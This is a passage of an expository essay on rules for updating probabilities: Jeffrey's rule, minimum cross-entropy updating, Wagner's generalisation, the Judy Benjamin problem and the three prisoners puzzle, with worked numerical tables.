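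Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, tested whether people keep their conditional probabilities the same when they revise their beliefs, as Jeffrey's rule requires. They asked participants to estimate probabilities for events in Jeffrey's standard example, in which someone looks at a cloth by candlelight and changes the probabilities of green, blue and violet from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A second experiment used two more scenarios, one where keeping the conditional probabilities the same seems justified and one where it doesn't. The results conformed roughly to Jeffrey's principle. This suggests that the principle describes fairly well how people revise their beliefs, but it can't show that they are right to revise them that way.

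### The same fact, learned in different ways

Conditioning on a certain event assumes rigidity too, and Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this can also go wrong. Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and you learn for certain that at least one landed heads. How likely is it that both did? Yablo considers three ways of finding out:

| How you learn that at least one coin landed heads | Probability of two heads |
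|---|---|
| A sign says that it is not the case that neither landed heads | 1/3 |
| You see one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, and the other is still in the air | 1/2 |
| You see a coin showing heads on two occasions, and it is equally likely to be one coin or two | 3/4 |

The first answer comes from ordinary conditioning, which keeps "only Al's", "only Betty's" and "both" equally likely. In the second case, the coin in the air has a 1/2 chance of heads. In the third, you are equally likely to have seen both coins or one coin twice, so the answer is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

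If you enter only "at least one landed heads" into minimum cross-entropy updating, the probability of two heads is always 1/3. In Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, you consider what your observation might have shown you, give each possibility a new probability, and use those probabilities to weight your old conditional probabilities. If you see a single coin showing heads, it is equally likely to be Al's or Betty's, and the probability of two heads is 1/2 either way.

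The standard reply is that the description of the second case omits part of your evidence, because you also learned that the coin on the left landed heads. Conditioning on that gives 1/2, so the case is not a counterexample to conditioning. Yablo sees nothing definitively wrong with this reply but doubts that it is practical in general. For the two sightings, you would need a prior probability for every way that the coins might have looked, and few people have such priors. Yablo also objects to limiting conditioning to evidence that gives no hint about how it came to be true, because you can't tell whether evidence meets that condition until you know what your new probabilities should be.

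Active conditioning still assumes rigidity. It has the form of Jeffrey's rule on a partition of what the observation might have shown, so it assumes that the probabilities conditional on each of those possibilities have not changed. It is often better to assume rigidity on this partition, but someone has to judge whether it holds there.

Yablo extends the idea with an example from Stephan Krämer. You think your ankle has a 0.5 chance of being sprained and, independently, a 0.5 chance of being broken. If a doctor says "sprained", the chance that it is broken stays at 0.5. If the doctor says "sprained, or sprained and broken", Yablo thinks that chance should rise, perhaps to 0.75. Yet the two statements are true in the same circumstances, so they impose the same constraint, and minimum cross-entropy updating must give the same result for both. You could explain the difference by conditioning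 on the doctor's choice of words, since a doctor is more likely to mention a fracture when there might be one. That requires a set of possibilities that includes what the doctor says as well as the state of the ankle.

### Evidence that supports overlapping sets

Carl Wagner objects that minimum cross-entropy updating no longer agrees with the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule when the evidence supports overlapping sets. He developed the extension in *Generalized probability kinematics* (1992) and used it to argue against entropy methods in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*.

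Suppose a parcel came from one of three depots, which you consider equally likely. Depots 1 and 2 use red stamps, and depots 2 and 3 use blue ones. The stamp on the parcel is smudged, and after looking at it you give red and blue a probability of 0.5 each. The evidence therefore puts a weight of 0.5 on "1 or 2" and 0.5 on "2 or 3". These sets share depot 2, so they aren't a partition of the depots.

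Wagner's rule divides the weight of each set among its members in proportion to their old probabilities:

Q(A) = Σ m(E) P(A given E),

where m(E) is the weight on the set E. Red contributes 0.25 to each of depots 1 and 2, and blue contributes 0.25 to each of depots 2 and 3. The result is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the sets don't overlap, the formula is Jeffrey's rule.

The formula applies only if you judge that, if you knew which set the clue supported, your old probabilities would still be right within that set. For the parcel, this means that if you knew the stamp was red, you would consider depots 1 and 2 equally likely. Wagner thinks that any true generalisation of Jeffrey's rule needs a condition of this kind, and that a formula without one is merely formal.

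The evidence also sets lower bounds on the new probabilities. Red entails "1 or 2", so "1 or 2" must have a probability of at least 0.5, and so must "2 or 3". The prior already gives each set 2/3. Minimum cross-entropy updating under these bounds therefore leaves every depot at 1/3, with a relative entropy of zero, compared with 0.059 for Wagner's answer. Wagner concludes that the two methods' agreement in Jeffrey's case is "simply a fluke".

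They can also disagree when the prior doesn't meet the bounds. In an example from Wagner's 1992 paper, you meet a stranger from a country with Catholics and Protestants in both the north and the south. The stranger says a phrase you half recognise. You assign probability 0.7 to its being something only a Catholic would say, 0.2 to its being a southern expression, and 0.1 to its being slang that people use everywhere.

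| | Catholic, north | Catholic, south | Protestant, north | Protestant, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wagner's rule | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Minimum cross-entropy under the bounds | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A northern Protestant could have said only the slang phrase, so that group's probability can be at most 0.1. Minimum cross-entropy updating lowers it to 0.1 and scales up the other three groups' probabilities in proportion, which happens to satisfy the remaining bounds. It makes no further use of the fact that two kinds of phrase point to southern Catholics.

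### What the bounds leave out

The natural reply is that the bounds contain only part of the evidence. Someone who knew only that "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" each have a probability of at least 0.5 would have no reason to abandon a prior of 1/3 for each of 1, 2 and 3. Wagner's rule also uses a judgement about what a red or blue stamp would mean, and the minimum cross-entropy update was calculated without it.

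Wagner's treatment of other bounds supports this reply. Suppose three outcomes have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and you learn only that none of them has a probability above 0.5. The prior already satisfies these bounds. Weights of 0.5 on each pair of outcomes and −0.5 on all three together would reproduce the bounds, and putting them into Wagner's formula gives 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24. But you have learned nothing that justifies this change. Wagner doesn't recommend the formula here, because a negative weight can't be the probability of a clue and he has no condition that would justify the result. When you have learned only bounds that the prior already satisfies, keeping the prior looks right.

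For the parcel, you can restore the missing information by working with stamps and depots together. This also reveals an unstated assumption in leaving the depots at 1/3 each. Depot 1 doesn't use blue stamps, so all of its probability must go with a red stamp. A red stamp has a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1/6 for "red and depot 2". Anyone who keeps the prior for the depots must therefore think that a red stamp makes depot 1 twice as likely as depot 2.

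Lukits (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Probability Kinematics Constrained by Conditionals*, uses a joint distribution of this kind to argue that the entropy principle doesn't contradict Wagner's rule but generalises it. You need a joint prior that covers both the clue and the outcome, and it must allow for the possibility that none of the clues appears. The following joint prior gives Wagner's answer:

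| Joint prior | Depot 1 | Depot 2 | Depot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red stamp | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue stamp | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| No stamp | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

You then require the red and blue rows to total 0.5 each. Minimum cross-entropy updating multiplies both rows by 1.5 and the bottom row by zero, which puts 0.25 in each of the four remaining cells. The depots' probabilities are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

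The "no stamp" row is essential. Without it, depot 1's entire 1/3 would be in the red row. For depots 1 and 2 to have equal odds there, depot 2 would also need 1/3 in that row. It would need another 1/3 in the blue row for the same reason, giving it a total of 2/3 instead of 1/3. In the table, depot 2 stamps all its parcels and the others stamp only half of theirs. Depot 2's probability therefore rises to 0.5 as soon as you notice a stamp, and your uncertain impression of the colour doesn't change it further.

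Suppose every depot stamps every parcel, and depot 2 uses red and blue equally often. For depots 1, 2 and 3, the red row is 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and the blue row is 0, 1/6 and 1/3. Both rows already total 0.5, so the update leaves every depot at 1/3, the answer Wagner regarded as a mistake. That answer is correct for these depots, and Wagner's condition fails, because a red stamp makes depot 1 twice as likely as depot 2.

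The result therefore depends on the joint prior, which Lukits chooses by maximising entropy. In the parcel example, if you fix only the depots' totals, maximum entropy divides each depot's 1/3 equally among the rows open to it. Depot 1 gets 1/6 for red and 1/6 for no stamp, while depot 2 gets 1/9 for each of red, blue and no stamp. Updating then gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which is neither Wagner's answer nor the prior. If you also fix the prior probability of no stamp at 0.99, the result is about 0.251, 0.498 and 0.251, and it approaches Wagner's answer as that probability approaches 1. The match is therefore close if the clues were very unlikely in advance, as a particular phrase from a stranger usually is, but it isn't exact in this example.

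The reply succeeds against the claim that Wagner's case refutes minimum cross-entropy updating, because Wagner gave the two methods different information. But the reply relies on a full joint prior, and Wagner designed his rule for people who may never have one and can judge only that their old probabilities still hold within each set. In the dissertation *Information theory and partial belief reasoning* (2016), Lukits accepts that the entropy principles are defensible only for people with sharp credences, meaning a definite probability for everything under consideration, and argues that rational people have them. This removes the objection for anyone who agrees, but others still have to judge how the clues bear on the outcomes.

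The reply also gives no particular reason to prefer relative entropy. The rows of the joint table form a partition, so the update is Jeffrey's rule, which many other divergences also reproduce.

The joint table also shows why the two methods agree in Jeffrey's original case. When the sets don't overlap, each outcome is compatible with only one of them, so the distribution over outcomes shows how much probability came from each set, and working with the outcomes alone loses no information. With overlapping sets, the 0.5 for depot 2 could come from red, blue or both, and you can't tell which from the distribution over depots. "Fluke" is therefore too strong a word for the agreement, though Wagner is right that it doesn't extend to overlapping sets when you minimise over the outcomes alone.

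## What should you believe after learning only a conditional probability?

Wagner's parcel is hard to judge without a calculation. Bas van Fraassen found a simpler case, in which the new information is a single conditional probability. Most people feel sure of the answer, but minimum cross-entropy updating gives a different one.

### Judy Benjamin's radio message

*A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) poses this question using the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol, part of the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. The area is divided into a Red half and a Blue half, each containing a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy considers the four quadrants equally likely. She radios her headquarters, and the duty officer says he doesn't know whether the patrol is in Red territory, but that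 if it is, the probability is 3/4 that it is in the Red Headquarters area. She learns nothing more before losing contact. What probability should she now assign to being in Red territory?

Most people answer 1/2. The officer told her what to expect if she is in Red territory, which seems to have no bearing on whether she is there. On this view, the Red Headquarters area gets 3/8, the Red Second Company area gets 1/8, and each Blue quadrant keeps its 1/4. Grove and Halpern (1997) report in *Probability Update* that when van Fraassen put the question to seminars and conference audiences, people overwhelmingly gave this answer.

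Judy can't condition on the message, because it doesn't correspond to any set of the four quadrants. She can't directly apply Jeffrey's rule either, because the officer gave no new probability for Red. But the message limits her posterior, so she can apply minimum cross-entropy updating.

### Why the rule favours Blue

You can write a conditional probability as an average. If the Red Second Company area has a value of 0, the Red Headquarters area 1, and all of Blue 3/4, the average is 3/4 exactly when the Headquarters area has three quarters of Red's probability. This is true however much probability Blue has, because Blue's value is 3/4.

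The exponential solution multiplies the probabilities of the two Red quadrants by 1 and exp(k), and Blue's by exp(0.75k), then rescales all three. The Red quadrants start with equal probabilities and must end in a ratio of 3 to 1, so exp(k) is 3. Blue's multiplier is therefore 3 to the power 0.75, or about 2.28. Red's overall multiplier is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, so after rescaling Red's probability falls and Blue's rises.

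| | Prior | Red kept at 1/2 | Minimum cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.351 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Blue | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| Relative entropy from the prior | 0 | 0.0654 | 0.0633 |

Splitting the relative entropy into parts, as in the derivation of Jeffrey's rule, shows why this happens. One part comes from changing the balance between Red and Blue. The other is Q(Red) × D, where D is the relative entropy of the new proportions within Red from the old ones. (Blue's proportions don't change, so they add nothing.) For odds of 3 to 1, D is about 0.131. If Red stays at 1/2, the first part is zero and flat, so moving a little probability from Red to Blue costs almost nothing. But it saves 0.131 for every unit moved, because less probability then sits in the region with distorted proportions. Some movement is always worthwhile,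 and the minimum satisfies

new odds of Red = old odds of Red × exp(−D).

Here exp(−0.131) is 0.877, so the odds of Red fall from 1 to 0.877 and its probability falls to 0.467.

D is positive whenever the new proportions differ from the old ones, so any announced odds other than 1 to 1 lower the probability of Red. Odds of 1 to 3 lower it by as much as odds of 3 to 1.

| Odds of Headquarters to Second Company, if in Red | D | Red | Blue |
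|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.131 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.316 | 0.422 | 0.578 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.637 | 0.346 | 0.654 |
| Limit as the odds grow | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area was leading Judy "to indulge in wishful thinking". Grove and Halpern raise a more serious objection. Suppose Judy knows that the officer is about to announce some odds other than 1 to 1, but not which. Every such announcement would make her more confident that she is in Blue territory, so it seems she should become more confident before she hears it. In *Updating Probability* (2017), Van Fraassen and Halpern generalize this into a requirement that a prior lie within the range of the posteriors it might lead to. Minimum cross-entropy updating violates the requirement here, and no prior over the officer's possible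 messages can reproduce its results. They note that Jaynes meant his principle for cases with no other information, and that the philosopher Jon Williamson explicitly defends the violation.

### The argument from the limit

In a footnote, van Fraassen added a point about the last row of the table that he had missed and P. M. Williams pointed out. As the odds grow, the probability of the Red Second Company area shrinks to zero. In the limit, Judy is sure that she isn't there, so she can condition on that. Three equally likely quadrants remain, two of them Blue, so Red has a probability of 1/3. Minimum cross-entropy updating approaches that value smoothly, whereas the intuitive answer keeps Red at 1/2 even at odds of a million to one and then has to jump to 1/3 in the limit.

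In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers, Continued*, van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986) made agreement with conditioning at the extremes their first principle for rules of this kind. They concluded that the intuition about Red was unreliable. But they also presented two other distance measures that agree with Jeffrey's rule and give Judy different answers. They saw no principled way to choose among the measures.

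Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, show that the choice is much wider than that, because the f-divergences generally disagree about Judy. Their formulas give the following results, where the Hellinger distance is the sum of (√Q − √P)² over the possibilities:

| What you minimise | Red at odds of 3 to 1 | Red as the odds grow |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.444 | 0.333 |
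| Relative entropy | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.483 | 0.333 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If you accept Williams's argument, it therefore rules out the last row, but it gives no reason to prefer relative entropy to chi-squared or the Hellinger distance. It also assumes that a message with extreme odds would tell Judy only that she isn't in the Red Second Company area, and several of the responses below reject that assumption.

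### Keeping Red where it was

Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, defend the intuitive answer. They use a rule that Richard Bradley proposed in 2005 and called Adams conditioning. It takes new conditional probabilities as its input and leaves the probability of the condition alone. If A is the condition and B₁, …, Bₙ are the ways it could be true, then for any event C

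Q(C) = P(C and not A) + P(A) × Σ P(C given A and Bᵢ) Q(Bᵢ given A).

For Judy, A is "Red" and the Bᵢ are the two companies' areas. The formula gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for the Red Headquarters area, 1/8 for the Red Second Company area, and 1/4 for each Blue quadrant.

Douven and Romeijn point out that this update is an instance of Jeffrey's rule, applied to the partition "Blue", "Red Headquarters" and "Red Second Company" with new probabilities of 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The case had seemed to need something beyond Jeffrey's rule only because the message doesn't give Red's probability. Someone who judges that the message is irrelevant to Red can leave that probability at 1/2.

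The same answer comes from minimising the reversed relative entropy, D(P||Q). It splits into parts in the same way as before, except that the old probability of Red now multiplies the part for the proportions within Red:

D(P||Q) = (part for Red against Blue) + P(Red) × (part for the proportions within Red).

The prior P(Red) is fixed at 1/2, so moving probability out of Red no longer reduces the second part, and the first part is smallest when the probability of Red doesn't change. The reversed relative entropy is 0.0719 with Red at 0.5 and 0.0741 with Red at 0.467.

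Minimising the reversed relative entropy, D(P||Q), fails when the odds are infinite. Every permitted posterior then gives the Red Second Company area a probability of zero. The prior gave it 1/4, so D(P||Q) is infinite for all of them and minimisation can't choose between them. Eva and colleagues include reversed relative entropy among the measures that reproduce conditioning in this case, but minimising it can't do so. Conditioning has to be applied separately, and the probability of Red then drops abruptly from 1/2 to 1/3.

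### Does learning "if A, then B" make A less likely?

Douven and Romeijn reply that the limit argument assumes that learning a conditional with certainty means conditioning on the material conditional, "not A, or B". Conditioning on this lowers the probability of A whenever A was uncertain and B wasn't already certain given A. They give an example where lowering the probability of A seems absurd.

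Sarah and Marian plan to have sundowners (drinks at sunset) at the Westcliff hotel tomorrow. Sarah thinks it might rain, but that they could then sit inside. Marian finds out that a wedding party will take the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." This gives Sarah no reason to think rain is less likely. But suppose she had given rain a probability of 0.4 and had been 90% sure they would have their drinks, whether or not it rained. Conditioning on "no rain, or no drinks" would reduce her probability of rain to 0.04/0.64, or about 0.06.

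Eva and colleagues answer that Sarah learns both the material conditional and that something will keep them from sitting inside if it rains. She regards that obstacle as independent of the weather. Rain and the obstacle both affect whether the sisters get their drinks, but neither causes the other. If Sarah adds the obstacle to her set of possibilities and conditions on it too, the probability of rain stays at 0.4.

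The answer saves conditioning but weakens the limit argument about Judy. If Sarah may infer an obstacle unrelated to the weather, then Judy may infer that the officer's odds rest on something unrelated to whether she crossed the border. Her probability for Red could then stay at 1/2 even if the message made Headquarters certain given Red. *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (Bovens 2010) discusses this limiting case. According to Eva and colleagues, Bovens at first thought that Judy's probability for Red should change, and later retracted the analysis.

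Keeping A fixed isn't always right either. In another of Douven and Romeijn's examples, someone has shot a jeweller and someone has stolen a gold watch from the shop. Kate thinks Henry may be the thief but strongly doubts he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate becomes less confident that Henry is the thief but doesn't change her opinion about the shooting.

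They cover such cases by minimising a Hellinger distance that weights each possibility by how reluctant a person is to change its probability. Suppose Kate gives a probability of 0.8 to Henry being the thief and 0.2 to his being the gunman. She then learns that if he is the thief, the odds are 3 to 1 that he is also the gunman. With equal weights, her probability that he is the thief falls to 0.71, and her probability that he is the gunman rises to 0.68. If the possibilities in which he is the gunman have 100 times the weight of the others, the two probabilities become 0.13 and 0.20.

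Douven and Romeijn admit that they have no account of where the weights come from, and suggest that choosing them may be a skill. They also understate the drawbacks of unequal weights. When you learn that an event occurred, minimising the weighted distance changes the odds between remaining possibilities that have different weights. The method then no longer agrees with conditioning, and that agreement was a reason for taking these distances seriously.

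### The case for the reversed measure

Eva and colleagues defend reversed relative entropy by appealing to accuracy, so that their case doesn't depend on opinions about Judy. A scoring rule is strictly proper if you always expect your own probabilities to be more accurate than any others. Each such rule gives a measure of how much less accurate you expect another distribution to be, and all these measures belong to the Bregman family described earlier. Only D(P||Q), which comes from the logarithmic score, is also an f-divergence and so guaranteed to agree with Jeffrey's rule. Eva and colleagues argue that if you want to follow Jeffrey's rule and also adopt the permitted posterior that you now expect to be most accurate, you should minimise D(P||Q) every time.

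Csiszar relied on the same overlap between the two families to argue for D(Q||P), but he put the new distribution first. Eva and colleagues put it second because they want to minimise the inaccuracy that a person expects before updating.

Reversed relative entropy fails Csiszar's test that learning facts in stages should give the same result as learning them all at once. For the two coins, it gives two heads a probability of 0.130 if both reports arrive together, but 1/9 (0.111) if they arrive separately and the second update must still satisfy the first report. Anyone who switches measures to keep the intuition about Judy must accept this inconsistency, as well as the correlation that the reversed measure introduces between the coins.

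### Treating the conditional as something true or false

McNamara's *Learning 'If'* (2024) enlarges the set of possibilities to get the intuitive answer without a new measure. Each possibility is an ordering of the four quadrants. The first quadrant is where Judy actually is, and the rest determine where she would be under other suppositions. "If you are in Red, you are in Headquarters" is true if the first Red quadrant in the ordering is the Headquarters area. Van Fraassen himself developed this interpretation of conditionals in 1976.

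There are 24 orderings, all equally likely for Judy. The conditional is true in the 12 that put Red Headquarters before Red Second Company. Judy is in Red Headquarters in 6 of these and in Blue territory in the other 6, so the probability of Red is 1/2 given that the conditional is true. By symmetry, it is also 1/2 given that the conditional is false. The officer's message raises the probability of the conditional from 1/2 to 3/4. Jeffrey's rule then leaves the probability of Red at 1/2 and gives the Red Headquarters area a probability of 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8.

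McNamara proves that this method always gives the same result as Adams conditioning. It is also minimum cross-entropy updating on the set of orderings, because it applies Jeffrey's rule to a partition. Minimum cross-entropy gives Red a probability of 0.467 when you apply it to quadrants and 0.5 when you apply it to orderings, because the two applications rest on different interpretations of what the officer told Judy.

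The method also avoids the sudden jump. If Judy becomes certain of the conditional, the probability of Red is still 1/2, because the conditional is stronger than "not Red Second Company". It is false in 6 of the 12 orderings that put Judy in Blue territory, whereas "not Red Second Company" is true in all 12. But McNamara's theorem implies that the method shares the limits of Adams conditioning. Learning a conditional alone never changes the probability of its antecedent (the part after "if"), so Kate's change of mind about Henry needs another explanation. The method is also unavailable to the many philosophers who deny that such conditionals are true or false.

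Mario Günther's dissertation takes a related approach based on Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. Günther replaces conditioning with a version of imaging, a method due to David Lewis that moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the nearest remaining one, instead of sharing it among all the remaining ones in proportion to their prior probabilities. This gives the intuitive answers for Judy and for test cases that Douven had collected. Its drawbacks are that imaging generally disagrees with conditioning about ordinary events and that you have to judge which possibilities are nearest.

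### How did the officer arrive at those odds?

Grove and Halpern think Judy should treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes. It can't be a true report of her own beliefs, because her probability for Headquarters given Red isn't 3/4 when the officer speaks. She can condition on headquarters having that belief, once her set of possibilities includes it.

In their model, headquarters has some probability for each quadrant, and Judy regards every combination of four probabilities that add up to 1 as equally likely. Let b be headquarters' probability for Blue, and h its probability for Headquarters given Red. Integrating over the combinations shows that

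- b is below a value p with probability p²(3 − 2p),
- h is below a value q with probability q,
- both are true with probability q × p²(3 − 2p).

The last is the product of the other two, so b and h are independent. Judy therefore learns nothing about b from hearing that h is 3/4, and the average of b remains 1/2. Grove and Halpern assume that Judy trusts headquarters and adopts the average of the probabilities it might assign, so her probability for Blue also stays at 1/2.

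An exact value of h has a prior probability of zero, so they treat an announced value as accurate to within some small margin. This also lets them avoid the limit argument, because an announcement that h is 1 then means only that h is very close to 1, and Judy's probability for Blue is still 1/2.

That escape depends on which messages headquarters could have sent. Even a message that completely rules out the Red Second Company area can affect the probability of Blue differently, depending on how headquarters chose it. If Judy asks whether she is in that area and headquarters, which knows, answers "no", the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. Suppose instead that headquarters always names one of the two companies and says "if you are in Red, you are in that company's area". It names the right one if she is in Red and tosses a coin if she is in Blue. Judy is certain to hear "Headquarters" if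 she is in the Red Headquarters area, and has a 1/2 chance of hearing it if she is in Blue. When she hears it, the two areas have equal weights, 1/4 × 1 and 1/2 × 1/2, so the probability of Blue stays at 1/2.

Grove and Halpern list their assumptions and accept that others would give different answers. The independence of b and h comes from how they spread Judy's opinions about headquarters. Suppose instead that she divides the map into a fine grid and thinks headquarters has ruled out some squares and considers the rest equally likely. She treats every combination of remaining squares as equally probable, so about half the Blue squares will remain. For odds of 3 to 1 within Red, three times as many squares must remain in the Headquarters area as in the Second Company area, and the most probable way for this to happen is for about 61% and 20% to remain, respectively. An average of about 41%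 of the Red squares then remain, so Blue's share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.41), or about 0.55. As the odds grow, it approaches 2/3.

In this model, conditioning raises the probability of Blue, as minimum cross-entropy updating does, though to a slightly different value. But the model supports minimum cross-entropy updating only weakly, because with a fine grid Judy would have thought it almost impossible that headquarters would announce odds as uneven as 3 to 1.

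Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the rule's answer as a kind of charity towards the officer, in which Judy assumes that the report leaves out no relevant information. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, reexamines the example behind this idea, adds one that supports Douven and Romeijn, and reaches a different account of what the rule assumes. Such charity is hard to justify in van Fraassen's story, because the radio failed straight after the message and Judy doesn't know what the officer was going to say next.

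What the officer left out could matter a great deal. Each of the following would give odds of 3 to 1 within Red:

| What headquarters knows | Red |
|---|---|
| A plane has searched two thirds of the Red Second Company area and found no one | 0.40 |
| Three quarters of patrols that cross the border end up in the Headquarters area, because of the paths there | 0.50 |
| Someone has heard a noise that is three times as likely if the patrol is in the Red Headquarters area as if it is anywhere else | 0.67 |

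The search lowers the probability of Red, the noise raises it, and the paths only redistribute it within Red. None of them gives Red a probability of 0.467. The intuitive answer is right if Judy thinks the officer's odds came from something like the paths, which the wording of the message suggests.

*Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (Grusdt and Lassiter, 2021) builds this kind of reasoning into a model of conversation. A listener starts with beliefs about what causes what, and considers which situations would have led a speaker to choose a conditional. Depending on the context, hearing the conditional can raise, lower or not change the probability of its antecedent. The model fits more of the examples than any fixed rule does, but the listener needs prior beliefs about speakers as well as about the world.

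### Adding what the message leaves unsaid

A defender of minimum cross-entropy updating can accept much of this and still use the rule. If the message implies that Red's probability hasn't changed, the defender can add that as a second constraint. Eva and colleagues prove that minimizing any f-divergence gives the intuitive answer when Judy requires both odds of 3 to 1 within Red and a probability of 1/2 for Red. They suggest that an opening such as "I can't be sure where you are" could convey the second constraint.

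Eva and colleagues then try to say in general when to add such a constraint. In one example, a scientist named Lena learns that she has miscalculated, and that one of her hypotheses makes an experimental result probable rather than improbable. If she already expects that result, she becomes more confident in the hypothesis. If she expects the result not to occur, she becomes less confident, and if she has no view, her confidence stays the same. They therefore propose that a person who learns "if A, then probably B" should require the probability of A to rise if B's prior probability was above 1/2, fall if it was below 1/2, and stay the same if it was exactly 1/2. They also consider replacing 1/2 with a stricter threshold for belief.

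Judy gets the right answer, since she began with a probability of 1/2 for being in a Headquarters area. But the proposal doesn't work for Lena, because it requires her confidence to rise without determining how far. "Higher than before" is an open constraint, like the report that a die's average is greater than 4.5. Reversed relative entropy keeps shrinking as A's probability approaches its old value, so no permitted posterior is the closest. If you read the requirement as "at least as high as before", minimizing reversed relative entropy leaves A's probability unchanged.

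*On Indeterminate Updating of Credences* (Huisman) draws the more radical conclusion that the rational response to a message like the officer's is a whole family of posteriors, and extends this to every kind of information traditionally handled by minimising relative entropy. Such a family reasonably describes Judy's beliefs if she has no idea how headquarters got its odds, but it is less helpful if she has to act. If the family includes values for Red from 0.40 to 0.67, and the patrol should change course only if Red is more likely than not, she can't tell from the family whether to turn around. The extension also covers the die with a reported average of 4.5, which raises a similar difficulty because many different faults in a die could produce the same average.

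## Can the rule be recast as conditioning on a larger set of possibilities?

Grove and Halpern added the officer's possible messages to Judy's set of possibilities and then conditioned on the one she heard. You can test any update this way by listing every combination of a state of the world and a message you might receive, giving each a prior probability, and conditioning on the message that arrives. If the result differs from what you get by applying a rule to the states of the world alone, the rule leaves out something you could have inferred from receiving that message rather than another.

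Minimum cross-entropy updating often fails this test, but plain conditioning can fail it too.

### The three prisoners

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) use an old puzzle to show how. Alan, Bob and Carl are in prison. Two of them will die, and Alan thinks each is equally likely to be the survivor. He asks the jailer, who knows the outcome, to name either Bob or Carl as someone who will die. At least one of those two will die in any case, so Alan argues that the answer can't affect his chances of survival. The jailer says "Bob".

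If Alan conditions on "Bob will die", he and Carl are left as equally likely survivors, and his own chance of surviving rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But it would also have risen to 1/2 if the jailer had named Carl, so by this reasoning Alan could have raised it to 1/2 without asking.

The larger space includes what the jailer says. Let s be the probability that the jailer says "Bob" if Alan is the survivor and either name would be true.

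| | Jailer says "Bob" | Jailer says "Carl" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan survives | s/3 | (1 − s)/3 | 1/3 |
| Bob survives | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Carl survives | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

After hearing "Bob", Alan's chance of surviving is s/(1 + s). If the jailer tosses a coin when there is a choice, s is 1/2 and Alan's chance stays at 1/3. It rises to 1/2 only if s is 1, meaning that the jailer always says "Bob" when Bob is going to die. But then, if Alan heard "Carl", he would be certain to die. So plain conditioning cannot be right for both answers, however the jailer chooses between them.

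Minimum cross-entropy updating on "Bob will die" also gives 1/2, because it reproduces conditioning. If the jailer tosses a coin, Alan would do better to ignore the answer. Grünwald and Halpern point out that ignoring the extra information works better than the standard rules in many situations of this kind.

### When plain conditioning passes

Suppose each message tells you that the true state lies in some set E. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a state x after the message is proportional to

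P(x) × P(you receive the message "E" given x).

Plain conditioning on E uses only the first factor. It gives the right answer if and only if the second factor is the same for every state in E that has a positive prior probability. The message then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two such states, so their odds don't change. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", because they picture a process that takes the exact state and reports only a set containing it.

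The condition always holds if the possible messages don't overlap, since each state then allows only one message. If two messages overlap and either could arrive, it can hold for both only if the overlap has a probability of 0 or 1. The prisoner's messages, "Bob will die" and "Carl will die", overlap when Alan survives, which has a probability of 1/3, so the condition can't hold for both.

With three messages there are more exceptions. Suppose a visitor asks the jailer to name any one of the three who will die. The jailer picks a prisoner at random, looks up his fate, says his name if he will die, and otherwise picks again. If the jailer says "Bob", plain conditioning is correct for the visitor, and Alan's chance of surviving is 1/2. This is because exactly one of the three survives, so the jailer has the same 1/3 chance of having to pick again whoever it is. When Alan asks, the jailer picks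 only between Bob and Carl, so he has to pick again half the time if Bob or Carl survives, but never if Alan does.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that every case of coarsening at random can arise from a procedure like the visitor's. In such a procedure, you choose a test without regard to the true state, and you may discard some readings and start again, as long as the chance of discarding is the same in every state.

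Suppose a medical trial measures the change in patients' blood pressure, but some patients drop out before the final reading. An analyst who assumes that the drug's effects had the same distribution in these patients as in the rest is assuming coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real trial in which physicians thought the effect on the dropouts was very different. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that, when there are finitely many possible observations, the observations alone can never rule out coarsening at random. Someone has to judge whether it holds, just as anyone who uses Jeffrey's rule has to judge whether rigidity holds.

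### Posteriors must average to the prior

Conditioning on messages has a simple consequence. If you multiply the probability of each message m by the probability of x given m, you get the probability of both together, and adding these up over all the messages gives

Σ P(m) P(x given m) = P(x).

Your possible posteriors, weighted by how likely you are to reach them, must therefore average to your prior. Alan's mistake breaks this law, because both of his possible posteriors are 1/2 and his prior is 1/3.

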